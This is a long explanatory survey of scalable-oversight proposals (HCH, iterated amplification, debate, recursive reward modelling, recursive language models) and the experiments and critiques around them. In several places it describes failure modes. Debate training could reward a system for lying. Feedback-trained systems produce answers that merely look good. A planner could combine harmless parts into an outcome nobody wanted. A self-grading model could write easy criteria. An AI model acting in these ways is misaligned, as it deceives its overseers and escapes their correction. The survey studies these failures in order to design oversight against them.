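Kennaway replied that even if the machine were fast, it would only help Hugh reach the same answer sooner than he would unaided. Christiano accepts something close to this in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky to which Christiano added replies. He agrees that amplification does no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. Since nobody can think for a million years, amplification could still be a very large gain.

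A more technical objection is that several different machines may fit the definition. Suppose that Hugh receives a yes-or-no question, asks the machine the same question, and repeats its answer. If the machine answers yes with probability p, so does Hugh. The definition requires only that these probabilities match, which they do for every p from 0 to 1, so the definition does not determine the machine's answer. If Hugh instead always gives the opposite of the machine's answer, then p must equal 1 − p, so p must be one half.

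The first case can arise by accident. In the chess analysis from *Implementing our considered judgment*, for example, the person may forget that a game can return to an earlier position. The answer for position A then depends on the answer for position B, which depends on the answer for A. Answering "White wins" for both positions may be consistent, and so may answering "White loses" for both, although the game is a draw.

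The commenter cousin_it suggested worse possibilities, such as HCH returning a "universal answer" that brainwashes any Hugh who reads it into giving the same answer, or holding an irrational belief that it can never justify. Christiano agreed that such solutions are possible in principle and that someone would have to rule them out. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, he thought the extreme case of an answer that spreads like a virus was unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions without consulting anything. He also hoped that people could examine their own reasoning closely enough to catch plausible failures of this kind.

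If they can't, his alternative is to allow only well-founded questions, where every series of subquestions ends with one Hugh answers by himself. A limit on depth achieves this. Let F_0(q) be Hugh's answer to question q without help, and let F_k(q) be his answer when he can consult F_(k−1). F_1 then depends only on F_0, F_2 only on F_1, and so on, so each has exactly one value for a given Hugh. Ought's budget has the same effect, because a helper always has fewer calls than the person who asked.

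The objection therefore applies to the unlimited ideal but not to a finite tree. It also applies if developers train a machine to predict what Hugh will say after he consults the same machine. The machine's predictions then influence the answers it is trained to predict, so predicting a bad answer can lead Hugh to give it.

### Versions with a predictor, a learner or a market

Nobody can build HCH exactly as defined, because it requires perfect copies of Hugh. Christiano describes three versions that people could build.

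For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This differs from P's prediction of what HCH would say, which would require P to predict the outcome of an enormous process that nobody has observed. To produce HCHᴾ, P only has to predict what a person using the existing machine would say, and developers can check the prediction by asking that person. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to predict less well but to be easier to implement.

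The version called max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A to search for the output that a person would rate most highly after consulting max-HCHᴬ. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier wording of the same text, compares this with a system that maximises the score HCH would give. The second system seemed much more likely to choose good actions, but developers could not train it by conventional methods because nobody can find out what score HCH would give.

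In HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ, traders take the place of the algorithm. The market predicts what a person will say after consulting the market.

None of these systems can be more capable than the predictor, learner or traders it consists of. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match the abilities of its learning algorithm and that the other two probably could not match theirs. One possible reason is that max-HCHᴬ, like RLHF, only needs people to recognise a good answer, though both also tend to produce answers that merely look good. A more guarded person accepts fewer of max-HCHᴬ's suggestions, which makes the system less capable but more likely to serve the person's interests. Christiano did not know whether a prudent person could have both the capability and a system that serves their interests.

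### HCH as a standard of judgement

Developers may want an AI system to do what a person would approve of after careful reflection, but "careful reflection" is too vague a target. Christiano proposed HCH as a precise specification of "a human's enlightened judgment". Under HCH, the enlightened judgment of a person, Hugh, about a question is the answer he gives when he can get every related question answered with the same care. This judgment starts from his own way of thinking and is stable, like the function J in Christiano's earlier essay.

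A stable answer can still be wrong, because Hugh's copies share his biases. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes with two settings, the person h and the time t that each copy has to think. Hugh may answer the same moral question differently with ten minutes than with a week, and the definition does not specify which answer is the enlightened one. Harth thought it unclear whether any choice of h would give superintelligent answers with t set to one hour.

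The proposal is also hard to check, because nobody has an independent record of anyone's enlightened judgement to compare with HCH. People can only ask whether it fits their ideas about good judgement, for example that a considered answer should take many points of view into account. Christiano said the proposal had plenty of problems but that he didn't know of anything better.

### Three million years of single days

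The commenter cousin_it asked for the hardest problem that a limited tree could solve if it had 10 levels and each person had one day and could ask 10 questions. The top level contains one person, the next 10, the next 100, and the tenth level a billion:

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10^9 = 1,111,111,111

About 1.1 billion units, each thinking for one day, contribute roughly 3 million years of thought. Christiano guessed that this was about enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity," at least if people could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

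The total amount of time is sufficient. Three million years of work would have kept 12,000 people busy every day for the roughly 250 years between Newton's early work on calculus and Einstein's theory of general relativity in 1915. That is probably more work than went into the relevant mathematics and physics. But the people who developed those fields studied for years before they contributed anything. In reply to Christiano, cousin_it noted that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what people at different levels of the tree would do all day.

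In a tree where each person sends questions to 10 people below them, about 90% of the people are at the lowest level and can't consult anyone. Someone there who needs a derivative but doesn't know what one is has one day to learn this from the text of the question. People at higher levels can use the answers from below, but each has one day to write 10 questions and read 10 replies. If a day has eight working hours, that leaves 48 minutes for each question and its reply, including time to think.

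Pointers make this easier in one respect, because they let a person pass on an equation she cannot read. Three million years of work might then produce general relativity without anyone in the tree understanding it.

### Running a program that nobody understands

People in a tree with pointers can carry out any computation, whether or not they understand it. The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, an internal state, and a table of rules. For example, if the machine is in state 4 and reads a 1, a rule might make it write a 0, move one place to the left and go into state 7. With suitable rules, a Turing machine can do anything a computer can do.

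A series of humans (each called H), each deliberating for a bounded time, can simulate a Turing machine. Each H looks up the current state and symbol in the machine's rule table, applies the rule, and passes the result to the next H. The tape can be as long as necessary because each H receives pointers to the rest of it, one to the left and one to the right, instead of its full contents. Ought concludes that recursion or iteration with pointers is computationally universal.

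Evan Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* shows how much of this power depends on the pointers. For the proof, Hubinger treats H as an algorithm that can solve any problem in P and assumes that training worked perfectly. Strong HCH can then answer any question that some program is guaranteed to answer in finite time. Without pointers, every question has to be fairly short, but the tree can still solve all problems in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the length of the input.

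H and her helpers never write out the tape. To find the symbol two places to the left of the head at step 1,000,000, H asks a few questions about step 999,999. Her helpers ask about step 999,998, and so on back to the start. The questions stay short because even a very large step number has few digits. In Hubinger's list, simple imitation reaches only P, and debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

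Real people do not resemble this H, since nobody can multiply a trillion numbers by hand, even though the problem is in P. The method would also be extremely slow. If each of the 1.1 billion people in the ten-level tree applied one rule, together they would do about as much as a laptop does in a second. Any hope that the tree could discover general relativity depends on people using their intelligence, which plays no part in the proofs about Turing machines.

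For the same reason, the proofs give no assurance that the result reflects H's judgement or aims. A person who only follows the table does not need good judgement, and Yudkowsky remarks that a trained, immortal dog could do the job. If decent people operate a Turing machine that runs a harmful program, their decency has no effect on the program. Yudkowsky argues that letting them write a different symbol whenever they liked would not help, because they would not know which symbols served a good purpose.

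The argument reverses John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man who speaks only English follows written rules to produce Chinese replies. Searle used the man's ignorance to argue that the system does not understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks that the system can understand Chinese even though the man does not, and that the man therefore could not express his own taste in food when the system orders a meal. Christiano had described to him a tree of people who live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, without anyone knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

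He asked how people who each have only one day, enough time to learn algebra, could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus. He could see how they might do it by operating a Turing machine that runs a more intelligent AI. But then the system's safety would depend on that AI, which would not inherit the people's good intentions. A civilisation of long-lived Christianos would worry him less, because its members could understand what they were building.

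Christiano replied that he does not assume a system is safe because its parts are. In his view, a system works against people's interests because something in it searches hard for outcomes people do not want. His plan is to start with weak agents that do not search in this way, combine them without introducing such a search, and repeat. He agreed that even well-meaning people could carry out a harmful search without recognising it, in which case the plan would have achieved nothing.

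This makes universality much less useful as an argument for the tree. Universality means that some set of instructions would let the people solve any problem a computer can solve, but Christiano needs instructions that people can find themselves and that leave them able to understand and judge the important steps. He described his dispute with Yudkowsky as being about whether thinking can be divided up this way, and proposed finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and testing them.

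## The human's task in amplification, debate and assisted evaluation

Nobody can employ a billion people for a day each, so three proposals from 2018 turn the tree into a way of training models. The person splits questions and combines the answers in iterated amplification, judges arguments in debate, and evaluates finished work in recursive reward modelling.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, let a human expert, H, use copies of the model in training as her assistants. They write Amplify^H(X) for H working together with several copies of the model X. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion Q_1, which a copy of X answers with A_1. She reads A_1 and writes Q_2, and so on until she has asked k subquestions. Then she writes her own answer, A. The system saves the whole exchange:

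τ = (Q, Q_1, A_1, …, Q_k, A_k, A)

X learns to get from Q to A in one step. H works too slowly to produce all the examples this takes, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate her. Four processes run side by side:

1. H answers questions with X's help, and the system records her decisions.
2. H′ learns from the records to predict what H would ask or answer next.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
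4. X learns to reproduce the answers from step 3.

H's work therefore affects X only through H′. She has to keep doing her part because X's answers keep changing and H′ has to learn how she would respond to the new ones.

At the start, X answers at random, so it doesn't help H. But H can answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then leave the easy parts of a slightly harder question to X. At each point, H and X together do a little better than X alone, and X keeps learning to match them. If X always matched them perfectly, the process would approach HCH.

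X has no outside score for its answers, so it has to learn what a good answer is from how H combines the answers to subquestions. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness splits further, into which routes or groups of passengers each design serves badly and how often the trains would be late. Someone then has to weigh a cheaper system against a more reliable one, which is a value judgement that X is supposed to learn along with the facts.

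The copies don't have to work together efficiently. If ten of them do only 10% better than one, X still has something better than itself to imitate. They can also work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a task is hard to do in parallel.

### Five puzzles without a human

The experiments tested this loop on five puzzles. In one, a rule sent each of 64 items to another item, and the task was to find where an item ends up after applying the rule up to 63 times. H could look up the result of a single step. To find where x ends up after six steps, H asked where x is after three steps, received y, and then asked where y is after three steps. Both questions could be answered without knowing that the original question was about six steps.

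H could work out the result of two or three steps from single look-ups. Once X had learned those answers, H could use them to answer questions about 4 to 7 steps, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31, and 32 to 63. In the other puzzles, X had to work out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions, add up a function over every input that fits a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the label of a group of connected points.

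Christiano and colleagues ran their experiments without human participants. For each puzzle, they wrote a program to play the role of the human, H, and called it between 6,000 and 24,000 times during training. They compared the resulting model, X, with one trained the ordinary way, which requires tens of millions of right answers. X learned almost as fast without seeing the right answers to the harder questions, but it used about twice as much computation per question.

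The experiments show that training can remain stable when a model learns from a target that depends on the model itself. X was always a little less accurate than the system it copied, and longer chains were a little less accurate than shorter ones, since several answers had to be right at once. But the puzzles came with exact rules for splitting them, like the multiplication in Ought's example. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split a question about transit systems. They also expect realistic tasks to need far more examples of H's work.

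### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue before a human judge. Both systems see a question and each gives an answer, which may match the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each to win.

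Suppose a judge asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

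A debate follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments and replies, so the judge never hears most of them, such as that Alaska is pleasant in summer or that Bali has better beaches. If both sides choose the strongest reply they can find at every turn, the path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can watch two professionals play one game of Go and conclude that the winner is probably better, without understanding the moves. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate with factored cognition because both reduce a hard question to something a person can check in a manageable time.

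Debate relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is false for a particular judge and subject, training will reward lying. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test, and ran one small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that could see only a few pixels of each image. Two players who saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

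With six pixels chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The random-pixel and debate figures are not quite comparable, because in the debates the judge chose between two digits instead of ten, though the honest player had to beat all nine possible lies to score a win. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest player won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Neither player could lie about a pixel, and the judge had no opinions to flatter, so the experiment is more a test of the rules than of human judgement.

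### The analogy with NP and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why short debates could settle very hard questions. They replace the person with an algorithm, H, that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time and returns true or false. If H answers questions directly, the system can solve the problems in P. If an AI system may propose a solution x and H only checks it, the system can solve the problems in NP. The answer is yes if:

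∃x. H(q, x)

meaning that some x exists which H accepts for question q. This corresponds to ordinary training on human feedback. Now let Bob respond to Alice's proposal with y:

∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y)

Alice wins if she can find an x that no reply can refute. Each extra round adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, which includes finding the best move in Go when the length of the game is limited.

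Counting primes shows how little the judge has to do. Alice claims that there are 78,498 primes below a million, of which 41,538 are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half and gives a count for each part, Bob picks one, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add Alice's counts and check whether that number is prime.

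The argument assumes a judge who applies a fixed rule without error. It also lets us choose a judge to suit each problem, though in practice we have to work with the people we have. Irving and colleagues infer that above some level of judging skill, debate is limited mainly by the debaters' ability, but they leave open whether people reach that level. The argument also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Real debaters may meet arguments so tangled that neither side can find the flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes part of this assumption with protocols in which the honest side can win within a limited running time.

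The more recent *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the judge has to read. It uses a form of cross-examination in which Alice writes out an entire computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For a computation of a million simple logical operations, the judge reads about 20 bits to find the step and three more to check it. The paper proves that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the size of the input.

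Reading just 23 bits is enough only because the judge already knows exactly which rule applies at every step. A person deciding whether a witness is reliable has no such rule. The proof also assumes all-powerful debaters, so it shows how short the judge's task could be, but not whether real systems could make it that short.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method in which the person evaluates work throughout. Developers first train a system A_1 on feedback that people can give unaided. A_1 then helps a person evaluate the work of A_2, A_2 helps with A_3, and so on. At step k, the person sees A_k's output along with help from A_(k−1), such as a summary, background information or the solution to a smaller problem the person gave it.

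Suppose developers want to train an AI system to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take a person far too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess how well the prose flows. The person reads these reports and scores the draft. Each helper's job is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it, so developers can train the helpers in the same way.

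This depends on evaluation being easier than production. The assumption fails for a bare yes-or-no answer, since checking a "yes" can take as much work as finding the answer. Leike and colleagues think it usually holds if the system also has to explain its answer, because checking an explanation is easier than producing one.

The person also has to make sure the helpers cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether a draft copies passages from other books, training may produce a system that is good at copying them. Leike and colleagues suggest having one system propose a list of things to evaluate and another look for omissions, while the person judges between them.

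With each step, the person does a smaller share of the work and trusts the helpers with more of the detail. If mistakes stay small from one step to the next, one can argue by induction that all the systems are safe, by showing that the first is safe and that the safety of each implies the safety of the next. Leike and colleagues did not know whether the mistakes would stay small.

### Summarising whole books

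OpenAI tried a version of this on a task that takes people more than a working day. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels and other narrative books averaging over 100,000 words. A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the book.

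Paid workers supplied the training data. For each task they saw a passage, or a group of lower-level summaries, along with summaries of what came before it. They either wrote a summary or chose the better of two written by the model, looking for coverage, accuracy and coherence. At the lowest level, workers took about 2.5 minutes to read the passage, four to write a summary, and 1.5 to compare two summaries. Including reading, a written summary or a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes, very close to the time Ought gives H. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours, and summarising it took another hour.

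For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two workers read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries scored in the same range, but on average the model did significantly worse than people. Its summaries often read like lists of events.

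Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single level. One reason is that workers judged a summary only against the text directly below it, which they had to treat as correct. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he was proposing marriage. A worker one level up could not have noticed the error. Information is also lost when every summary is accurate. If a novel builds up resentment between two people through dozens of small details, each detail may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, and the theme is then missing from the summary of the whole book.

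Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let workers consult the original text, with the summaries as an aid. That would have been closer to recursive reward modelling as Leike and colleagues describe it. They decided against showing workers the original text because the model could take in only 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) at a time, and because it would have made the workers' task harder.

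The workers were also less isolated than H is supposed to be. They typically worked through all the opening passages of a book in a row, which saved time because they remembered what they had just read. They therefore knew more about the story than the model did on the same task. Higher in the tree, their judgement depended on the model's summaries, and they agreed with one another less when those summaries were incoherent. Training on the whole tree was no better than training on its first small branch, and Wu and colleagues could not fully explain why.

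### How much each scheme asks of one person

H probably has the hardest task in amplification, because she has to work out what a question depends on before anyone has answered it. If she compares two transit systems and forgets about wheelchair users, the copies below her are unlikely to mention them.

In debate, the systems have to find the points that matter. The judge in the holiday example had not thought about the passport, and Alice brought it up because it helped her win. Debate can give the judge context that nobody knew to ask for, provided that one side benefits from supplying it. A debate can also be much shorter than the corresponding tree. If a judge can compare any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best of 1,000, because Bob can respond to any answer except the best one by naming a better destination. With amplification, comparing the destinations in pairs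 would take a tournament of about ten rounds.

The drawback is that the judge has to decide on the basis of one line of argument, and many conclusions depend on a lot of weak evidence, no piece of which settles anything. Alice could summarise the evidence and let Bob attack any part of her summary. Irving and colleagues say this works perfectly when the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but they are not sure it works in general. The judge may also have to rule on things she doesn't understand. Two systems arguing about a proof thousands of pages long could narrow their dispute to whether one line follows from three others. Someone who has never heard of a "forgetful functor" may still see that the line follows, but Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on this.

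In principle, recursive reward modelling places the fewest restrictions on the person. She may know the purpose of the task, read the original and take as long as she likes. Only the helpers' jobs have to be separable from the rest. In practice, much of this freedom can disappear. Workers in the book project could not look at the book even when they doubted a summary.

All three schemes need someone to get the small judgements right. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) object that the original papers assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. In safety research, a subtask might be deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model reveals about whether the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts would disagree on the answer, and splitting the question further may not help. Bowkis and colleagues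 think splitting is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whether the parts are easier to judge in safety research is an open question.

They also doubt that anyone knows how to combine such judgements. Ten papers may each provide evidence that a model is safe, but if all ten depend on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, together they provide little more evidence than one. A person who sees only one paper can't detect this, so the person or system that combines the judgements has to.

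An alternative is to leave the task whole and divide the supervision among specialists. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses complementary labels, which mark options as incorrect. For example, a heart specialist might be unable to diagnose a patient but sure that the problem isn't the heart. This drops Ought's simplifying assumption that everyone has the same background. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, compares debate and recursive reward modelling with a method that scores each step of a model's reasoning, and concludes that it is too early to rank the three for systems in real use.

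### Whether a trained model keeps the human's steps

Iterated amplification discards the tree of subquestions. X learns which answer goes with which question, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it will generally not follow the steps H took. In the puzzle with 64 items, H finds the halfway point and continues from there, but X has to produce the final position directly and may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues welcome this, because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately is often much less efficient than thinking about them together.

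But distillation weakens one of the tree's main attractions, which is that people can inspect every step. Afterward, only the training answers come from steps that people can inspect. X may give the same answers as the tree on every practice question and then do something different on an unfamiliar one, and it leaves no subquestions for a person to check. A program could compare X's answers to the puzzles with the right ones, but its answer about which transit system to choose could only be compared with another run of the tree.

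Debate has the same gap, because once training is over, developers can stop as soon as the system has stated its answer, without holding a debate. They hope the system has learned to give answers it could defend. Debate does not restrict how the system is built or how it thinks. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage because restrictions might make the system weaker than its competitors.

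OpenAI's book summariser kept its tree of intermediate summaries, so someone who doubts a sentence in the final summary can trace it through the lower summaries to a passage in the book. Wu and colleagues did not train a model to summarise a whole book in one step. That would have required a model able to read the whole book at once, and it would have saved little computing, because most of the computing went into summarising the passages.

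### Models that split their own tasks

Newer systems also keep the tree while they work, but a model decides how to split the task. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text outside the model, which writes short programs to look at parts of it and calls itself on the pieces. This resembles Ought's pointers because the model can pass on text it has not read. The systems handled inputs more than ten times longer than the underlying model could take in. Across four long-text tasks, GPT-5 did a median of 26% better this way than when it repeatedly condensed the text to fit.

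*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) formalizes the idea by defining a recursive model as a function from text to text, just as Ought defined H. When the model needs a subquestion answered, it pauses while a fresh copy works on it, then continues with the copy's answer added to its text. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each copy reads only its own part of the work and returns only its answer. Unlike OpenAI's workers, these copies are self-contained. The paused model also resumes exactly where it left off, whereas Ought had to hand a half-finished page to a new person.

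Most of this work uses very shallow trees. Zhang and colleagues allowed only one level of calls by default. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeats their core experiments with the models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and reports that deeper recursion can lead to redundant calls, long delays and badly formatted answers.

These systems aim for better performance, not oversight. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the same division of labour for safety. A very capable planner splits a task into parts that an AI system of roughly human ability can solve and judge. The planner then combines the solutions, and a separate checker tests whether the result is correct. In training, the planner's reward is the checker's score plus the scores of the parts. People regularly retrain the human-level system on tasks they can judge themselves, so that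 it keeps up as their values change.

Mai and colleagues want to keep people involved, and they say that recursive reward modelling removes them entirely after the first round. But Leike and colleagues have a person give feedback at every step, with a shrinking share of the work. In Mai and colleagues' proposal, people never see the hard task and influence it only through a model that imitates their judgement.

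The proposal depends on what Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalisation, the hypothesis that a planner rewarded for acceptable parts will also combine them acceptably. They give the example of an AI system booking a restaurant for a group. Asking people what they like, finding a place that suits everyone and booking a table are each harmless. But a planner could combine the same three parts in a way nobody wanted, by booking a table at every restaurant anyone mentions and only then looking for one that suits everyone.

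To reduce this risk, they would limit how the planner may combine parts, keep the parts from becoming so simple that all the difficulty lies in combining them, and have the human-level system judge a summary of the whole plan. They have not yet tested any of this. Adding up the parts' scores could also lead the planner to invent many easy parts. And the checker has to recognise a correct solution to a task beyond human ability, which for many tasks is the problem that oversight is meant to solve.

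In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which one model splits the task, does the work and evaluates it. Before a copy of the model starts on a subtask, the model that delegated it writes a list of weighted criteria, which nobody can change afterwards. When the copy finishes, another run of the same model scores its work from 0 to 1 on each criterion. The copy's reward is the weighted total, or 0 if it did not complete the subtask.

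A model that grades its own work could learn to write easy criteria. To prevent this, Lyu and colleagues have several copies attempt the same subtask and use an outside check to see which succeeded. The model gets one reward for criteria that rank the successes above the failures and another for useful delegation. For example, an act of delegation that led to four of a task's ten smallest parts earns 0.4, but only if the whole task succeeded.

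On two benchmarks, the system beat earlier recursive systems by an average of 5.4 and 13.1 points. Training the model to write better criteria accounted for most of the gain, and also made it better at the work itself. No person splits, judges or combines anything in this system. The environment shows whether the whole task succeeded, and a program or another model can check the subtasks used to train the criteria. A transit plan would get no such feedback for the ten years or so it takes to see how the transit system performs, so a person would still have to decide what counts as success.

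## Whether hard questions split into parts that need no context

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling can help with a hard question only if it has parts that people can judge one at a time. The factored cognition hypothesis is that such parts exist. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano applied it to the knowledge in AI models. They thought it plausible that a substantial share of this knowledge can be supported by an argument in which a person could understand every step, though the whole argument might be far too long to read. This is roughly the same as saying that a large HCH tree could compute the answer. The argument doesn't have to match how the model reached its answer, since the model may have used shortcuts that no person would understand.

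Some problems split easily. Factories divide the making of a car among hundreds of people who each do one job, and anyone can divide a long multiplication. But developers who rely on splitting as their main way of supervising AI need every subproblem that matters to split. If a project had 200 essential subproblems and each had an independent 99% chance of splitting cleanly, the chance that all 200 would split is only about 13%. A problem that won't split need not be a disaster if people notice, because someone can then spend a month on it. It is worse if the problem seems to have split but the parts leave something out and nobody notices.

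A problem can also split into parts that still need context. A contract divides easily into clauses, but someone who sees only clause 14 may not know that clause 2 gives "delivery" an unusual meaning. Ought wanted to build on "small and mostly context-free contributions", and "mostly" allows a few sentences of background. The hypothesis therefore needs limits on how long each part takes and how much background comes with it. Without them, it rules out almost nothing, since nearly any progress on a problem could count as solving a part of it.

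### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought tested a version of the hypothesis on reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert and published the results in January 2020. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film has a progressive view of relations between men and women. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims supported by short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

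The judges did not see the review, and they judged each step without seeing the rest of the argument. Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 judgements. For comparison, Ought also showed people claims with no argument (depth 0) and claims with quotations but no subclaims (depth 1). The full arguments had depth 2 and an average of 4.2 steps. People who saw only a claim could only guess. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly.

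| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures are too favourable, because Ought chose the pass mark for each depth after seeing the results. It looked for the rule that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of the accepted claims true. For the full arguments, this meant passing a step only if even the most sceptical judges gave it more than 23%. Three other rules that Ought reported had accuracies of 55%, 59% and 67%, and rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The results also don't show whether full arguments work better than quotations alone.

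The pass mark mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and gave most of the false claims an average of more than 50%. Requiring every step to pass guards against this, but it makes long arguments hard to accept. With 4.2 steps, accepting 42% of true claims is about what one would expect if each sound step independently passed 81% of the time. Ought hoped to move on to trees of depth 5, where the same rule would reject even more true claims unless the steps were much easier to judge.

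One of the false claims shows how a quotation can mislead people who see nothing else. The claim was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as "a movie about slumming brats". Someone with only these words has good reason to think of schoolchildren, but the reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review, such cases have this form:

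P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The second expert had read the review and could see that the claim was wrong, but could reply only with a quotation of about 200 characters. The clues to the activists' ages were scattered through a text of perhaps 5,000 characters.

Missing evidence was even harder to point out. One argument was for the claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the review emphasised the film's politics and expressed excitement that the film was spreading. Nothing connected the excitement with the politics, and the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked this gap, and the second expert could not point it out with a quote. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one of its rules and found that judges had overlooked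 missing evidence in eight.

Part of this problem is easy to fix. Ought proposed letting the second expert explain an objection in words, and "one of them is a college graduate" would have been enough to refute the claim about high-school activists. This works because the expert has read everything and knows which sentence to write. People with the full context did all the splitting in this experiment, so it tested whether people without that context can judge the parts of an argument and provides little evidence about whether they can produce them. The experiment was also stricter than necessary, because the review was only a page long and a judge with 15 minutes could have read all of it. The short quotations simulated tasks in which the source is too long for the judge to read.

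Some context may be impossible to summarize. One of the reviews has a paragraph about a film heroine's small humiliations, including one in which a stranger in a bar spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole leaves little doubt that the reviewer liked the film, but no sentence in it says so. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases but did not test this.

### The comparison with companies and crowdwork

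Companies have been dividing intellectual work among people for a long time and with a lot of money at stake. Some critics of factored cognition think that this record already answers the question. Their argument has five steps:

1. HCH has the structure of a bureaucracy. Each person has a little time and a piece of the problem, and hands smaller pieces to others.
2. Organisations have had every reason to learn how to split intellectual work, and they are still bad at it.
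3. The main cause is that people find it hard to work out and pass on what others need to know. Selfish employees make this worse, but most employees mean well.
4. The units in HCH are people or imitations of people, so they would have the same difficulty.
5. Making advanced AI safe involves so many subproblems that some of them will be ones people cannot split.

The critics conclude that splitting problems cannot be the main method of making AI safe.

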